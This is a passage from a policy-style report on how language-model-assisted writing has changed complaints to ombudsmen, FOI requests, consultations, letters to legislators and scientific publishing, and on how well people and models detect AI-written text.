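It is also unclear whether AI caused the rise. In *What are people complaining about?*, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman blames failing services and doesn't mention AI. Complaints rose in every service area, as one would expect if writing had become easier for everyone. But they rose by 65% for benefits and tax, 46% for housing, 41% for children's services and 23% for adult care, so conditions in particular services probably mattered too. AI could also help explain the large rise for benefits, since claimants may be among the people who used to find a formal complaint hardest to write.

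The pattern extends beyond England's councils. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum used freedom of information requests to get three years of monthly figures from a dozen British complaint bodies. Complaint numbers generally rose, but none of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed how much AI contributed.

### Length and invented law

The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, has given the fullest official account of what LLM-assisted complaints contain. Harris (2026), in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*, reports that in a small sample, up to a third of people's replies to the service's initial assessments seemed to be written largely by AI. Some of these replies were helpful, but others cited laws that don't exist, misquoted regulations or referred to past decisions the service never made.

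The longest documents came from claims firms and lawyers, who often charge customers a fee. In extreme cases, they have answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages. At two minutes a page, such a reply takes nearly seven hours to read, not counting time spent checking citations. It may contain an important fact that the ombudsman missed, but other people's complaints wait while a caseworker looks for it, and a tired caseworker may overlook it.

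Invented law does less lasting damage than an invented fact, because an official can look up a statute but may have no way to check what a social worker said on the phone. Legal references can also be made quick to check. South Korea has introduced a service for verifying case numbers, which Schmitz and colleagues describe as a response to AI-written court filings.

German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance, have received more and longer claims. Some courts attribute most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to claims written with AI, and some letters ran to over 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues note that more people now contest a refusal because it is easy, though there is no evidence that their chance of success has increased.

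That last point is less damning than it sounds. Suppose a court used to hear 100 claims and 30 succeeded. If it now hears 155 with the same success rate, about 46 succeed, so 16 more people get benefits that the authorities had wrongly refused. The extra claims would be worthless only if they added no wins, which would require the success rate to fall from 30% to about 19%.

### Complaints sent to the wrong office

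Two European Union bodies publish figures that separate complaints they can act on from the rest. One is the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It received 3,490 complaints in 2025, up from 2,264, according to Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025*. Of the 2025 complaints, 2,249 were outside its mandate, often because they weren't about the EU administration. It opened 492 inquiries, up from 415.

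The European Data Protection Supervisor handles complaints about how EU institutions use personal data. It received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 in 2024, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. Only 133 of the 2025 complaints were admissible, though that was 23% more than in 2024.

The table shows these figures beside those for English councils. "Passed" means that the English ombudsman upheld the complaint, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry, or the data protection supervisor found the complaint admissible. Because these tests differ greatly, the two percentages in each row can be compared with each other but not with those in other rows.

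| Body | Extra complaints | Extra cases that passed | Share that passed the year before | Extra cases as a share of extra complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English council ombudsman (decided complaints) | 2,346 | 155 | 18% | 7% |
| European Ombudsman | 1,226 | 77 | 18% | 6% |
| EU data protection supervisor | 2,170 | 25 | 19% | 1% |

In all three, the average complaint became less likely to point to a problem the office could act on, but the office learned about more such problems overall. Both of the report's opposed arguments are partly right about complaints. Which effect matters more depends on how quickly an office can set aside the complaints it can't use. An office that sorts them quickly gains from the extra cases, but if sorting takes up investigators' time, receiving more complaints that are mostly unusable can leave the office finding fewer real problems than before.

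The European Ombudsman thinks part of its surge in complaints came from AI tools telling people that it existed. This is a separate cause from easier writing, and it explains the errors well. When a chatbot recommends the wrong office, the result is a well-written complaint that nobody there can act on. In some cases the complaint also names an EU institution that has nothing to do with the matter, so the Ombudsman's staff can't simply redirect the person to that institution as they used to. The grievance may still be real. Someone who complains to the EU's data protection supervisor about a private company may well have had their data misused, and the same complaint would have been useful if the model had named the right authority.

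### Requests for information

Freedom of information (FOI) laws let anyone ask a public body for records it holds. Officials learn little from a request except what somebody wants to know. The public benefits from the answer, so more requests could leave the public better informed even if every request were badly written.

The cause of the rise is uncertain here too. Lawyers writing in Local Government Lawyer suspect that AI is behind the recent growth in British information requests, since a requester can now write to many bodies at once for free, but they acknowledge that no one knows what share of requests AI wrote. *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence*, guidance from the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warns requesters that AI tools can introduce errors or make a request more complex than necessary. For example, a badly drafted request may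 ask for "all correspondence relating to" a school when the parent only wants one inspection report.

mySociety's *Improving FOI and Parliamentary Questions* (2026) identifies a bottleneck that matters more than the requests themselves. mySociety, a British charity, runs a website through which people make FOI requests. It points out that requests are spread over thousands of authorities, whereas complaints about refused requests all go to one regulator. As the queue there grows, an authority that wants to withhold something knows it will be a long time before anyone overrules it. More requests could therefore mean less disclosure from the authorities that are most reluctant to disclose.

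mySociety's remedy is to publish more of the answers. If 40 people ask a council what it spent on temporary housing, one published answer can serve all of them and everyone who would have asked next. Australia's government has instead considered bringing back fees for requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones.

### What earlier silence meant

One argument for easier writing is that complaint counts have always depended on how readily people write in, as well as on the harm done. Suppose a council misses the bins of 1,000 households in each of two districts. In the first, 10% of the households complain. In the second, where fewer people are used to writing formal letters, 2% do. The council receives 100 complaints from the first district and 20 from the second, so it sends its spare lorry to the first. If language models raise the rate to 12% in both, the council receives twice as many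 complaints in total, but it can see from the equal counts that the two districts were equally affected.

There is good evidence that small obstacles keep people from contacting public bodies. Schmitz and colleagues cite a study of Boston, where an app for requesting city services led to 33% more reports. The app came years before ChatGPT, and it saved people from having to find and phone the right department, not from having to write. Still, a report made through an app can identify a real problem, such as a pothole, just as a letter can.

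Harris argues that some vulnerable people and people with neurodevelopmental conditions can now explain a complicated experience more clearly and confidently, which helps the ombudsman identify the main issue sooner. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) adds that a chatbot may prompt people to act by offering to draft a complaint when they describe a problem. This reaches people who didn't know they could complain, but it will also produce some complaints from people who didn't much want to make one.

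Some public budgets are set on the assumption that not everyone who is eligible will apply. Schmitz and colleagues note that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many eligible people have claimed in the past. If language models helped the rest to claim, officials would receive far more applications, though every one might be correct.

### Consultations and letters to legislators

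When a government consults on a new rule, officials want facts and arguments they may have missed, and one good letter can supply those. They also look at how many people are on each side. That count was always a poor measure of public opinion, because people choose whether to respond. But because responding took effort, the count was some evidence of how strongly people felt. Lohmann made the same argument about protests.

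An invented example shows how easier writing changes what a count of responses means. In a town of 10,000 people, 200 strongly oppose a bypass and 3,000 mildly favour it. When writing a response takes an hour, only the strong opponents do it, and the council receives 200 letters against and none for. When a model cuts the time to a few minutes, a third of the mild supporters also write, and the count becomes 200 against and 1,000 for. The new count is closer to what the town thinks, but the council can no longer tell from it that the opponents care much more. The count also becomes more representative only because writing is easier for both sides. If just one side has an organiser who sends its supporters a link, the count mostly reflects the organiser's success in getting them to respond.

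Organisers distorted counts of consultation responses well before language models. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net-neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for 8.5 million of them, many in the names of real people who hadn't agreed. A 19-year-old student who supported the rules used software to submit another 7.7 million under invented names.

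In *More than a Million Pro-Repeal Net Neutrality Comments Were Likely Faked* (2017), the data scientist Jeff Kao found 1.3 million comments that followed a single template, with synonyms swapped. After setting aside duplicates and templates, he could still estimate that more than 99% of the remaining comments favored keeping the net neutrality rules. He could identify the fakes because they shared a template, which comments written afresh by a language model would lack.

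In 2025, the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area considered rules to reduce sales of gas water heaters and furnaces. It received more than 20,000 comments against them through CiviClick, which sells AI-powered software for advocacy campaigns, and its board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. The Los Angeles Times reported that the regulator's staff had contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they hadn't written. The sample was too small to show how many comments were false, and the board may have had other reasons for its vote. But the board could not have told from the emails alone how many people had sent them.

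Governments elsewhere have reacted by discounting what they receive. Schmitz and colleagues report that Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block some submissions to a consultation on the national energy plan, and that officials in Japan and Germany dismissed consultation responses in batches. Dismissing responses this way keeps a campaign from distorting the count, but officials also miss any new facts those responses contain.

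Letters to elected representatives have the same double use. *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023) reports an experiment in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether representatives treat machine-written letters differently. In 2020, they sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 US state legislators. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, wrote the others. Legislators replied to both kinds about equally often on three of the six issues, and replied to GPT-3's emails about two percentage points less often on the other three.

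Legislators' offices mostly mistook the model's emails for letters from constituents. At the time, they had little reason to suspect anything, and the model was far weaker than today's. The replies show that someone with a model could have made an issue look as though it mattered to hundreds of voters. They don't show that legislators changed their minds, or even read the emails, since staff answer much of the mail. Offices may be more suspicious now, and if so, they will also discount letters from real constituents who write well.

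They also have more to read. One aide quoted by PoliticsHome remembers a British MP's office getting about 1,000 emails a month in the late 2010s and now sees up to twice as many. The aide has changed offices, and email campaigns have grown for other reasons, so this is only weak evidence of how much AI has added.

### Who should pay, and for what

Charging a fee is the quickest way to reduce the number of submissions. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had already responded with fees or other obstacles in 17% of the cases they studied. Like any costly signal, a fee helps readers only if it deters weak claims more than strong ones. Britain has tried two fees, with very different results.

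From 2013 to 2017, workers had to pay to bring a claim to an employment tribunal. Claims fell by almost 80%, but the success rate barely changed, as two barristers pointed out in the New Law Journal. If 60 of every 100 claims had been good, about 20 claims would have remained, 12 of them good, so the fee would have kept out 48 good claims along with 32 bad ones. The government conceded that it had no basis for saying only the stronger cases went ahead, according to *Sarah Bowen reviews the Supreme Court’s landmark decision*. The Supreme Court struck down the fees. It concluded that the fall in claims was so sharp and lasting that many people must have found the fees unaffordable, according to Employment Cases Update's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor [2017] UKSC 51* (2017).

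A fee screens people by what they stand to gain and what they can afford. A worker with a 90% chance of recovering £300 in unpaid wages has a claim worth £270 on average. Another with a 10% chance of winning £10,000 has a claim worth £1,000. A non-refundable fee of £400 deters the first worker but not the second, even though the first is much more likely to be right.

Since April 2025, the Financial Ombudsman Service has charged professional representatives £250 for each case after their first ten in a year, while consumers still pay nothing. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers making “fewer but better” complaints to FOS*, these representatives brought 29,300 new cases in the last quarter of 2024 and 2,100 in the same quarter of 2025. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Charging professional representatives one year on*, their success rate rose from 25% to 37%. The share of cases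 they withdrew or abandoned fell from more than a third to 19%.

This fee probably worked better because a claims firm files in bulk, can judge which of its cases are weak and can afford to pay for the strong ones. The fee is also charged to the people who were sending the 200-page replies. But the mix of cases changed at the same time, with far fewer about unaffordable lending, so the fee may not explain all of the improvement. And 37% only matches what consumers were achieving on their own in 2024/25, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

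Some justified complaints may have disappeared too. At a success rate of 25%, the 29,300 earlier cases would have included about 7,300 justified ones, compared with roughly 800 among the later 2,100. The service reports that more people now complain to it directly and keep all of their compensation. If most of the missing customers did so, the fee removed a middleman and did the public little harm, but nobody has shown how many gave up instead.

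### Identity checks, length limits and forms

An identity check can let a public body see how many people are writing to it again, without charging them. It would have stopped most of the fake net-neutrality comments, and it lets an office limit how much each person submits. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity systems for the most exposed services partly for this reason. An identity check can't make a letter show effort as it used to, because 20,000 real people can still each send one by pressing a button. It also keeps out some people with good reason to write anonymously, such as a care worker reporting an employer, and people who have no accepted documents.

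Officials could avoid much of the problem by reading consultation responses only for facts and arguments, counting each argument once however many letters contain it, and measuring opinion separately with a survey of randomly chosen residents. Campaigns would then gain nothing by sending more letters, but they would still gain by finding better arguments, which officials want.

Length limits address a problem that fees and identity checks don't, because neither of those makes a letter shorter. A limit of, say, four pages makes writers decide what matters, and a language model can help them do that as easily as it can pad a letter. Limits are hardest on people with complicated cases, such as a parent describing five years of failures by a school. An office can make this easier by letting caseworkers ask for more once they know what they need. None of the bodies described here seems to have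 tested such a limit.

At least one public body has figures from before and after it moved complainants from email to a structured form. In October 2025, the European Ombudsman stopped registering emailed complaints. It now answers them with a standard reply that explains its mandate and links to an online form, which guides people through what a complete complaint needs. About 67% of complaints were outside its mandate from January to October, compared with 47% in November and December.

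If the number of complaints within the mandate stayed the same, the number outside it must have fallen by more than half. But the figures don't show how many people with a valid complaint received the standard reply and didn't pursue it. The Ombudsman could check by following up a sample of the emails. A form can also ask for facts that people leave out of a letter, such as the date of a decision or whether they have already complained to the institution. A drafting tool for job advertisements could similarly ask the employer questions before writing.

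Some bodies try to improve what the models write. Bradford Council's *Guidance on using AI to write your complaint* offers residents prompts that tell the model to use only the information they provide and not to invent facts or legal references. Publishing these prompts costs almost nothing and excludes no one, but it helps only with people who read the guidance and want to be accurate. *Using AI to write complaints*, from the ombudsman of Western Australia, includes a similar prompt. If the ombudsman's staff detect AI in a complaint, they may also ask the person to rewrite it in their own words. That is easy for a confident writer, but someone who used a model because they couldn't write the complaint themselves may never send a second version.

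## Scientific papers

Reviewers who know the field judge most papers submitted to journals, whereas few complaints get an independent verdict. Papers are also public and dated, and many appear online as preprints before a journal accepts them. Researchers can therefore check how well a preprint's prose predicted the reviewers' later decisions.

Among preprints from 2023 and early 2024, complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication if the authors had written unaided, but a lower chance if they had used a language model. An editor who can't tell which papers were written with a model learns much less from the prose than before. Researchers who write English as a second language may have gained the most from the models, but the best-known estimates of that gain are probably too high.

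### How many papers language models help to write

The latest estimate, by Holzwarth and colleagues, covers open-access biomedical papers. They put the share of papers with some help from a model at 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, reaching 89% in December 2025. Authors used models more to interpret their work than to describe it. In passages of equal length from December 2025, the share was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

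The figures for other fields are older. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues) estimated that by September 2024 models had substantially modified 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts but only 7.7% in mathematics. For economics, *The Behavioral Signature of GenAI in Scientific Communication* (Askitas, 2025) estimated that authors had used a model for 16 to 19% of abstracts after March 2023. These figures cover only sentences or abstracts, so these fields may not be as far behind biomedicine as they seem.

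### Complex prose and publication

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, collected 2.1 million preprints, posted between January 2018 and June 2024, from arXiv (mathematics, physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). To identify LLM-assisted papers, they compared the words in each abstract with those in abstracts from before 2023 and in GPT-3.5's rewrites of those earlier abstracts. Estimates for whole collections of text rely on the same idea, but a single abstract has few words, so the method will misjudge some papers.

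They measured complexity with the Flesch reading-ease score:

score = 206.8 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word.

An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about 43. With 25 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word, it scores about 12, which means it is much harder to read. The score doesn't distinguish elegant long sentences from tangled ones, so the study measures the length of words and sentences more than the quality of the writing.

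Kusumegi and colleagues checked which preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. In all three archives, more complex papers were more likely to have been published among those that showed no sign of language-model use, but less likely among those that did. The same pattern appeared in reviewers' scores for all 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. It also appeared when the researchers measured promotional language instead of complexity.

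Suppose an editor starts with the papers whose writing is most complex. In this invented example, 60% of the complex papers written without an LLM are good, compared with 40% of the plain ones. Among LLM-assisted papers, 40% of the complex ones and 60% of the plain ones are good. LLMs tend to use long words, so a larger share of the LLM-assisted papers are complex.

| | Complex prose | Plain prose |
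|---|---|---|
| Written unaided | 40 papers, 24 good | 60 papers, 24 good |
| LLM-assisted | 70 papers, 28 good | 30 papers, 18 good |
| All papers | 110 papers, 52 good (47%) | 90 papers, 42 good (47%) |

When everyone wrote unaided, the editor's habit meant that 60% of the papers read first were good, compared with 48% of the whole pile. In the mixed pile, the habit makes no difference. The prose is still informative, but only to someone who knows which papers a model helped to write. If nearly all papers are LLM-assisted, as in biomedicine, and the reversal still holds, the editor should start with the plain ones. But it is very uncertain whether the reversal still holds, because the study's data end before the newer models arrived, and no one seems to have estimated the relation again.

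It is also unclear why the relation reversed. Complex prose may indicate that an author left more of the work to the model. Someone who asks for a grammar check keeps most of their own sentences, while someone who asks for a whole abstract gets the model's long words throughout. Complex prose would then be a useful sign of carelessness. Or reviewers may have come to dislike ChatGPT's style and marked papers down for it, regardless of the quality of the research. Whether a paper was published can't distinguish between these explanations, because the reviewers who judged the research had also read the prose.

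*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. Among 69,209 articles on health informatics, the LLM-assisted ones had about as much visibility and impact as the others. But all of these articles had been published, so the comparison leaves out the weak papers that editors rejected and is compatible with a reversal among submissions.

### Did authors who used a model write more?

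Kusumegi and colleagues counted authors as adopters of language models from their first flagged abstract. Compared with similar authors who had no flagged abstracts, adopters then posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. For this part of the study, the researchers left out the core fields of AI, which were growing fast anyway.

Researchers who adopted language models may already have differed from those who didn't. A researcher who has just won a large grant may start using ChatGPT and also write more papers, without one causing the other. Liang and colleagues found that computer scientists who posted at least three preprints a year as first author used models somewhat more than those who posted fewer. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and don't claim that the models caused the rise.

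*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) identifies a more specific flaw. Researchers are counted as adopting a language model when a detector first flags one of their papers. Each paper is another chance to be flagged, so months without a flag tend to be months with fewer papers than usual. The month before "adoption" is always a month without a flag. In a simple version of their statistical model, if the detector flags a share p of papers at random, average output in that month is 1 − p times its normal level. If p is 20%, output appears to rise from 80% of normal to 100%, a gain of 25%, although researchers' underlying productivity hasn't changed.

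The flaw is large in real data too. Renault and colleagues rebuilt the arXiv analysis and found a gain of about 43%. They found a gain of about 35% when they flagged papers at random instead, and about 45% when they flagged papers containing an ordinary word such as "data" or "find".

In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), Kusumegi and colleagues accept that the flaw is real but argue that it doesn't explain the whole gain. When they flagged papers at random at the same rate as their detector, the gain measured with the detector was still about 13% higher than the gain from random flags. By a rough calculation, that leaves well under half of the original arXiv estimate, though they think random flags exaggerate the flaw. They also compared the output of authors flagged in 2023 in the first halves of 2022 and 2024, which avoids the quiet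 month. Output rose by 17 to 25%, and the same test on years before ChatGPT showed no rise.

Adopters probably increased their output, but by less than the headline figures suggest. The newer tests can't rule out that something else, such as a grant, explains the increase, and the comparison of 2024 with 2022 has no control group. The reversal in complex prose doesn't depend on adoption dates, so this dispute doesn't affect it.

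### Writing in a second language

Kusumegi and colleagues used authors' names and institutions to guess who was a native English speaker. Among adopters of language models with Asian names at Asian institutions, output rose by about 89% on both bioRxiv and SSRN. Among adopters with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, it rose by 40% on bioRxiv and 46% on SSRN. The gap was smaller on arXiv, where output rose by 24% for the Caucasian-name group and by either 43% or 38% for the Asian-name group, since the paper gives both figures.

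The flaw in the dating could account for part of these gaps, because the false gain grows with the share of papers flagged. If the detector flagged 30% of one group's papers and 10% of the other's, their output would seem to rise by 43% and 11% respectively, even if models had no effect. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that in 2025, 72% of biomedical papers from countries where English isn't the main language had a model's help, compared with 37% from English-speaking countries. Their estimates were 85% for South Korea and 28% for the United Kingdom. Kusumegi and colleagues don't give corrected gains by language background in their reply.

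There is better evidence that the papers now read alike. Before 2023, biomedical authors from non-English-speaking countries used certain uncommon English words, such as "exacerbating" and "invaluable", much less often than authors from English-speaking countries. By 2025, the difference had almost disappeared.

Whether readers lose anything by this depends on why complex prose used to predict publication. It may have reflected care, since a team that spends years on a problem can often explain it precisely. Or reviewers may have preferred authors who sounded like native speakers, in which case science is better off without that bias. Both are probably true to some degree. To separate them, researchers could give reviewers the same study in both rough and edited English, and compare their scores with a measure that doesn't depend on prose, such as whether other laboratories can reproduce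 the result.

The loss of fluent writing as a sign of quality matters most where nobody reads closely. A reviewer who spends a day on a paper can check its methods, but an editor sorting fifty submissions in a morning needs a shortcut. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will turn to authors' reputations and institutions instead. A biologist at a little-known university could then write fluent English with a language model, but the fluency would no longer help, and the new filter would be harder to get past. Newcomers on Freelancer.com face much the same problem.

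### Invented references

Invented references are the easiest of a language model's errors to count, because researchers can check whether a reference exists. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against large databases. Some real references fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they counted only the increase in unmatched references over the rate before ChatGPT. They estimated that by August 2025, invented references made up about one in 260 references on arXiv, one in 370 in published biomedical papers and one in 50 on SSRN. That implies roughly 147,000 invented references in these collections in 2025.

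Most invented references were scattered among real ones. Papers in which at least half the references failed to match were still rare, so the usual cause seems to be that an author accepted a model's suggestions without checking them. These authors tended to be inexperienced. On arXiv, last-named authors whose papers contained invented references had published 62% fewer earlier papers than their counterparts on comparable papers.

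Peer review catches few of these invented references. Zhao and colleagues traced preprints on bioRxiv to their published versions and found that 85% of the invented references remained. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gives each paper three to five reviewers, but *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the detection company GPTZero found 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted in 2025, about 1% of all accepted papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that 2.3% of papers at a 2026 conference on computing education had invented references. The Next Web describes another count, which found an invented reference in one paper in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026.

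One invented reference does a reader little direct harm, since the search for it fails. But a few minutes' checking is enough to avoid invented references, so finding one is good evidence that the author checked little else. ArXiv's moderators don't systematically check reference lists, yet the papers they rejected had invented references at 4.5 times the rate of the papers they accepted. Invented references may stop being a useful sign of carelessness once authors have software that removes them automatically.

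Language models can also help authors find real sources. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who adopted language models cited 12% more books than before and slightly newer work, with no shift towards famous papers. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with invented references, the real references favoured prominent authors. The findings may differ because some researchers use a model to search for sources while others let it choose what to cite.

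### More papers and new rules

Boboris reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier. Easier writing doesn't seem to be the main reason. Contaldi (2026) found that outside computer science, submissions grew by about 8% a year from 2022 to late 2025, no faster than in earlier years, although authors had ChatGPT for most of that time. The jump came in early 2026, soon after the release of models that can work alone on a problem for long periods. It was largest in mathematics, where authors had used models least for their prose in 2024. Submissions there rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later.

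This suggests that the newer tools do much of the research as well as the writing. An AI agent did the analysis for Contaldi's own paper and wrote the first draft in under four hours. Contaldi thinks this would otherwise have taken at least a week. The extra papers may contain real results, but submission counts don't measure how many do.

arXiv has responded with a series of restrictions:

- Since late 2025, computer scientists have had to show that a journal or conference has accepted a review article or position paper before arXiv will post it, according to The Decoder.
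- Since January 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). An email address at a research institution used to be enough.
- Since May 2026, authors have risked a one-year ban if a paper proves that they didn't check a model's output. 404 Media quotes the reasoning: "we can't trust anything in the paper".
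- Since October 2026, each person has been able to submit only two new papers a month.

The endorsement rule judges authors by their connections instead of judging their text, as Kusumegi and colleagues feared editors would do. The monthly limit is fairer to newcomers, and it makes prolific authors choose their best two papers, which readers can't easily do for themselves. Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of published science to how much time volunteer moderators have. So far, it has hardly affected the pace. Most of the growth in mathematics came from additional authors with one or two papers each, and Contaldi found no visible fall in submissions in the first three weeks.

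Other bodies have tried broader bans. In 2023, the machine-learning conference ICML prohibited text written by language models, except as part of an experiment. SocArXiv, a social science repository, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to reduce its moderators' workload, as its director Cohen (2026) explains. Banning a topic saves work, but it also excludes good papers.

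arXiv's one-year ban is better aimed, because it punishes carelessness instead of the use of a model. Research integrity experts doubt that anyone can enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Software could check every reference list on submission, but a person would still have to review the results. After two rounds of automatic matching, Zhao and colleagues still had about 1.5% of references unmatched, most of them probably real. At that rate, about half of all papers with 50 references would set off an alarm.

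## Whether readers can tell, and what disclosure does to trust

arXiv can punish authors for invented references because anyone can check that a reference doesn't exist. Readers can rarely prove that a language model wrote a text, and most of them can't even guess well. People who often write with language models do much better, at least with articles that a model wrote from start to finish, and by late 2026 the best models could recognise such text almost without error. Writers could simply say that they used a model, but those who do usually lose some of their readers' trust. Since August 2026, EU law has required labels on some AI-generated text, but it exempts text that a person has properly checked.

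### The discount on every text

Suppose an employer receives 100 well-written cover letters. Applicants wrote 50 of them unaided, and 40 of those applicants would do the job well. A language model drafted the other 50, and only 20 of those applicants would do it well. If the employer can tell which letters the model drafted, they can estimate an 80% chance that an unaided writer is suitable and a 40% chance for a model user. Otherwise, they have to estimate 60% for everyone, which is 20 points too low for the unaided writers and 20 points too high for the model users.

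The discount grows as more people use models. If a model drafted 90 of the 100 letters and the success rates stayed the same, every applicant would get 44%. Careful writing would then give an applicant almost no advantage. Something similar happened on Freelancer.com, where tailoring lost value even in letters written without the site's tool.

### What people looked for before ChatGPT

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments with 4,600 people, using models that are now very old. Participants read self-descriptions from job, dating and home-rental profiles, some by real users and some by a model, and judged which were which. In the three main experiments they were right 50 to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Paying them for correct answers or telling them after each answer whether they had been right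 barely helped.

The participants still agreed with each other slightly more often than they would have by chance, because they shared mistaken ideas about how to spot AI writing. They took grammatical errors and long words as signs of AI, although both were more common in the human profiles. They also thought mentions of family suggested a human writer, but these were equally common in human and AI profiles.

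A separate group rated the same profiles for repetition and nonsense, without having to say who wrote them. A simple rule based on those ratings identified the source 58.8% of the time. So the profiles contained some usable clues, but the people looking for AI relied too much on the wrong ones.

Such mistakes are easy to exploit. Jakesch and colleagues used earlier participants' judgements to select AI-written profiles that people would find especially human. New participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles written by people.

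### Readers who use language models themselves

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, got a very different result. They used 300 non-fiction articles, half from American publications and half written by a model from the same titles and subtitles. Four people who rarely or never wrote with language models judged 60 of the articles. They correctly identified 57% of the AI articles but mistook about 52% of the human ones for AI, and were confident in their answers.

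Five people who often used language models for writing identified 93% of the AI articles in the same batch and mislabeled about 3% of the human ones as AI. They then judged all 300 articles, including some that a model had paraphrased or rewritten to avoid detection. Their majority vote was wrong about one article.

The more experienced readers noticed words that AI favours, such as "testament" and "crucial", quotations that all sounded like the same speaker, and vaguely optimistic endings. The less experienced readers suspected any unusual word or neutral tone. They also expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than AI, when people make more.

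The five readers weren't equally reliable. One relied heavily on informality as a sign of human writing and caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer model that used more contractions and slang. The same reader caught none when o1-pro was instructed to sound human. An employer with one experienced recruiter therefore can't count on the accuracy that five readers reach by voting.

Later studies mostly agree with Jakesch and colleagues that ordinary readers struggle to tell AI text from human text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people judged human and AI news text, and their average scores for the two differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. They could not reliably recognise text from any of the six models. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, includes one in which 63 German university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, only slightly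 better than chance. The recruiters in the Dutch cover-letter study did no better than chance.

These results are compatible, because a few skilled readers hardly change the average of a large group. Russell and colleagues also used whole articles, which give a reader more evidence than a short profile. They gave their model only a title and subtitle, so it had to make up the substance as well as the wording.

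That last difference may matter most for public text. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), people who often used AI were no better than others at recognising AI translations of books. A translation takes its events and characters from a human author, so it lacks clues such as invented quotations or an empty argument. The same is largely true of a complaint that someone wrote in clumsy English and asked a model to fix. Experienced readers may therefore be good at spotting text when a model supplied the content, but much worse when it supplied only the prose.

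Some writers also try to hide their use of a language model. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters were fairly good at spotting survey answers written with a model, but the researchers think this was mainly because respondents made little effort to disguise them. A job applicant has more reason to disguise a model's help.

### Asking a model instead

Readers can now use a language model to check whether AI wrote a text, rather than rely on their own judgement. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave language models one document at a time and asked who had written it. Across about 36,000 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of those written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents. GPT-6.1 Sol was about as accurate overall and cost less than three cents per document.

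The table applies these error rates to the invented employer with 50 letters of each kind. It shows how likely an applicant is to be suitable, given what the reader decided about the letter.

| Who judges the letters | Letter judged human | Letter judged AI |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who can't tell | 60% | 60% |
| Russell and colleagues' inexperienced readers | 61% | 59% |
| One of their frequent users, on average | 77% | 41% |
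| Gemini 4 Carbon | 79% | 40% |
| Someone who always knows | 80% | 40% |

A good detector would thus remove nearly all of the discount on careful writers. But the error rates were measured on text that was entirely human or entirely AI, and many real letters mix the two. When a person had the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, the best models detected AI prose in only about 80% of documents. Some of those edits changed a median of only 2% of the words, so missing them did little harm.

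Desai and colleagues also tested whether models could tell who had come up with a text's claims, events and organisation, which is closer to what most readers want to know. The best models answered correctly at least 96% of the time when AI had written up a person's ideas. They were less reliable when a person had put a model's ideas into their own words. In a small sample, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 98% of such texts and Gemini 4 Argon only 30%. An applicant who rewords a chatbot's suggestions may therefore still get past many detectors.

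Language models' ability to identify authors from their text threatens people who need to write anonymously. Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. Identification works mainly on people who have published a lot online, and rewriting a text with AI only partly hides its author. A regulator who runs complaints through such a model to check for AI text could discourage well-known specialists from reporting what they know.

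### Suspicion in a mixed crowd

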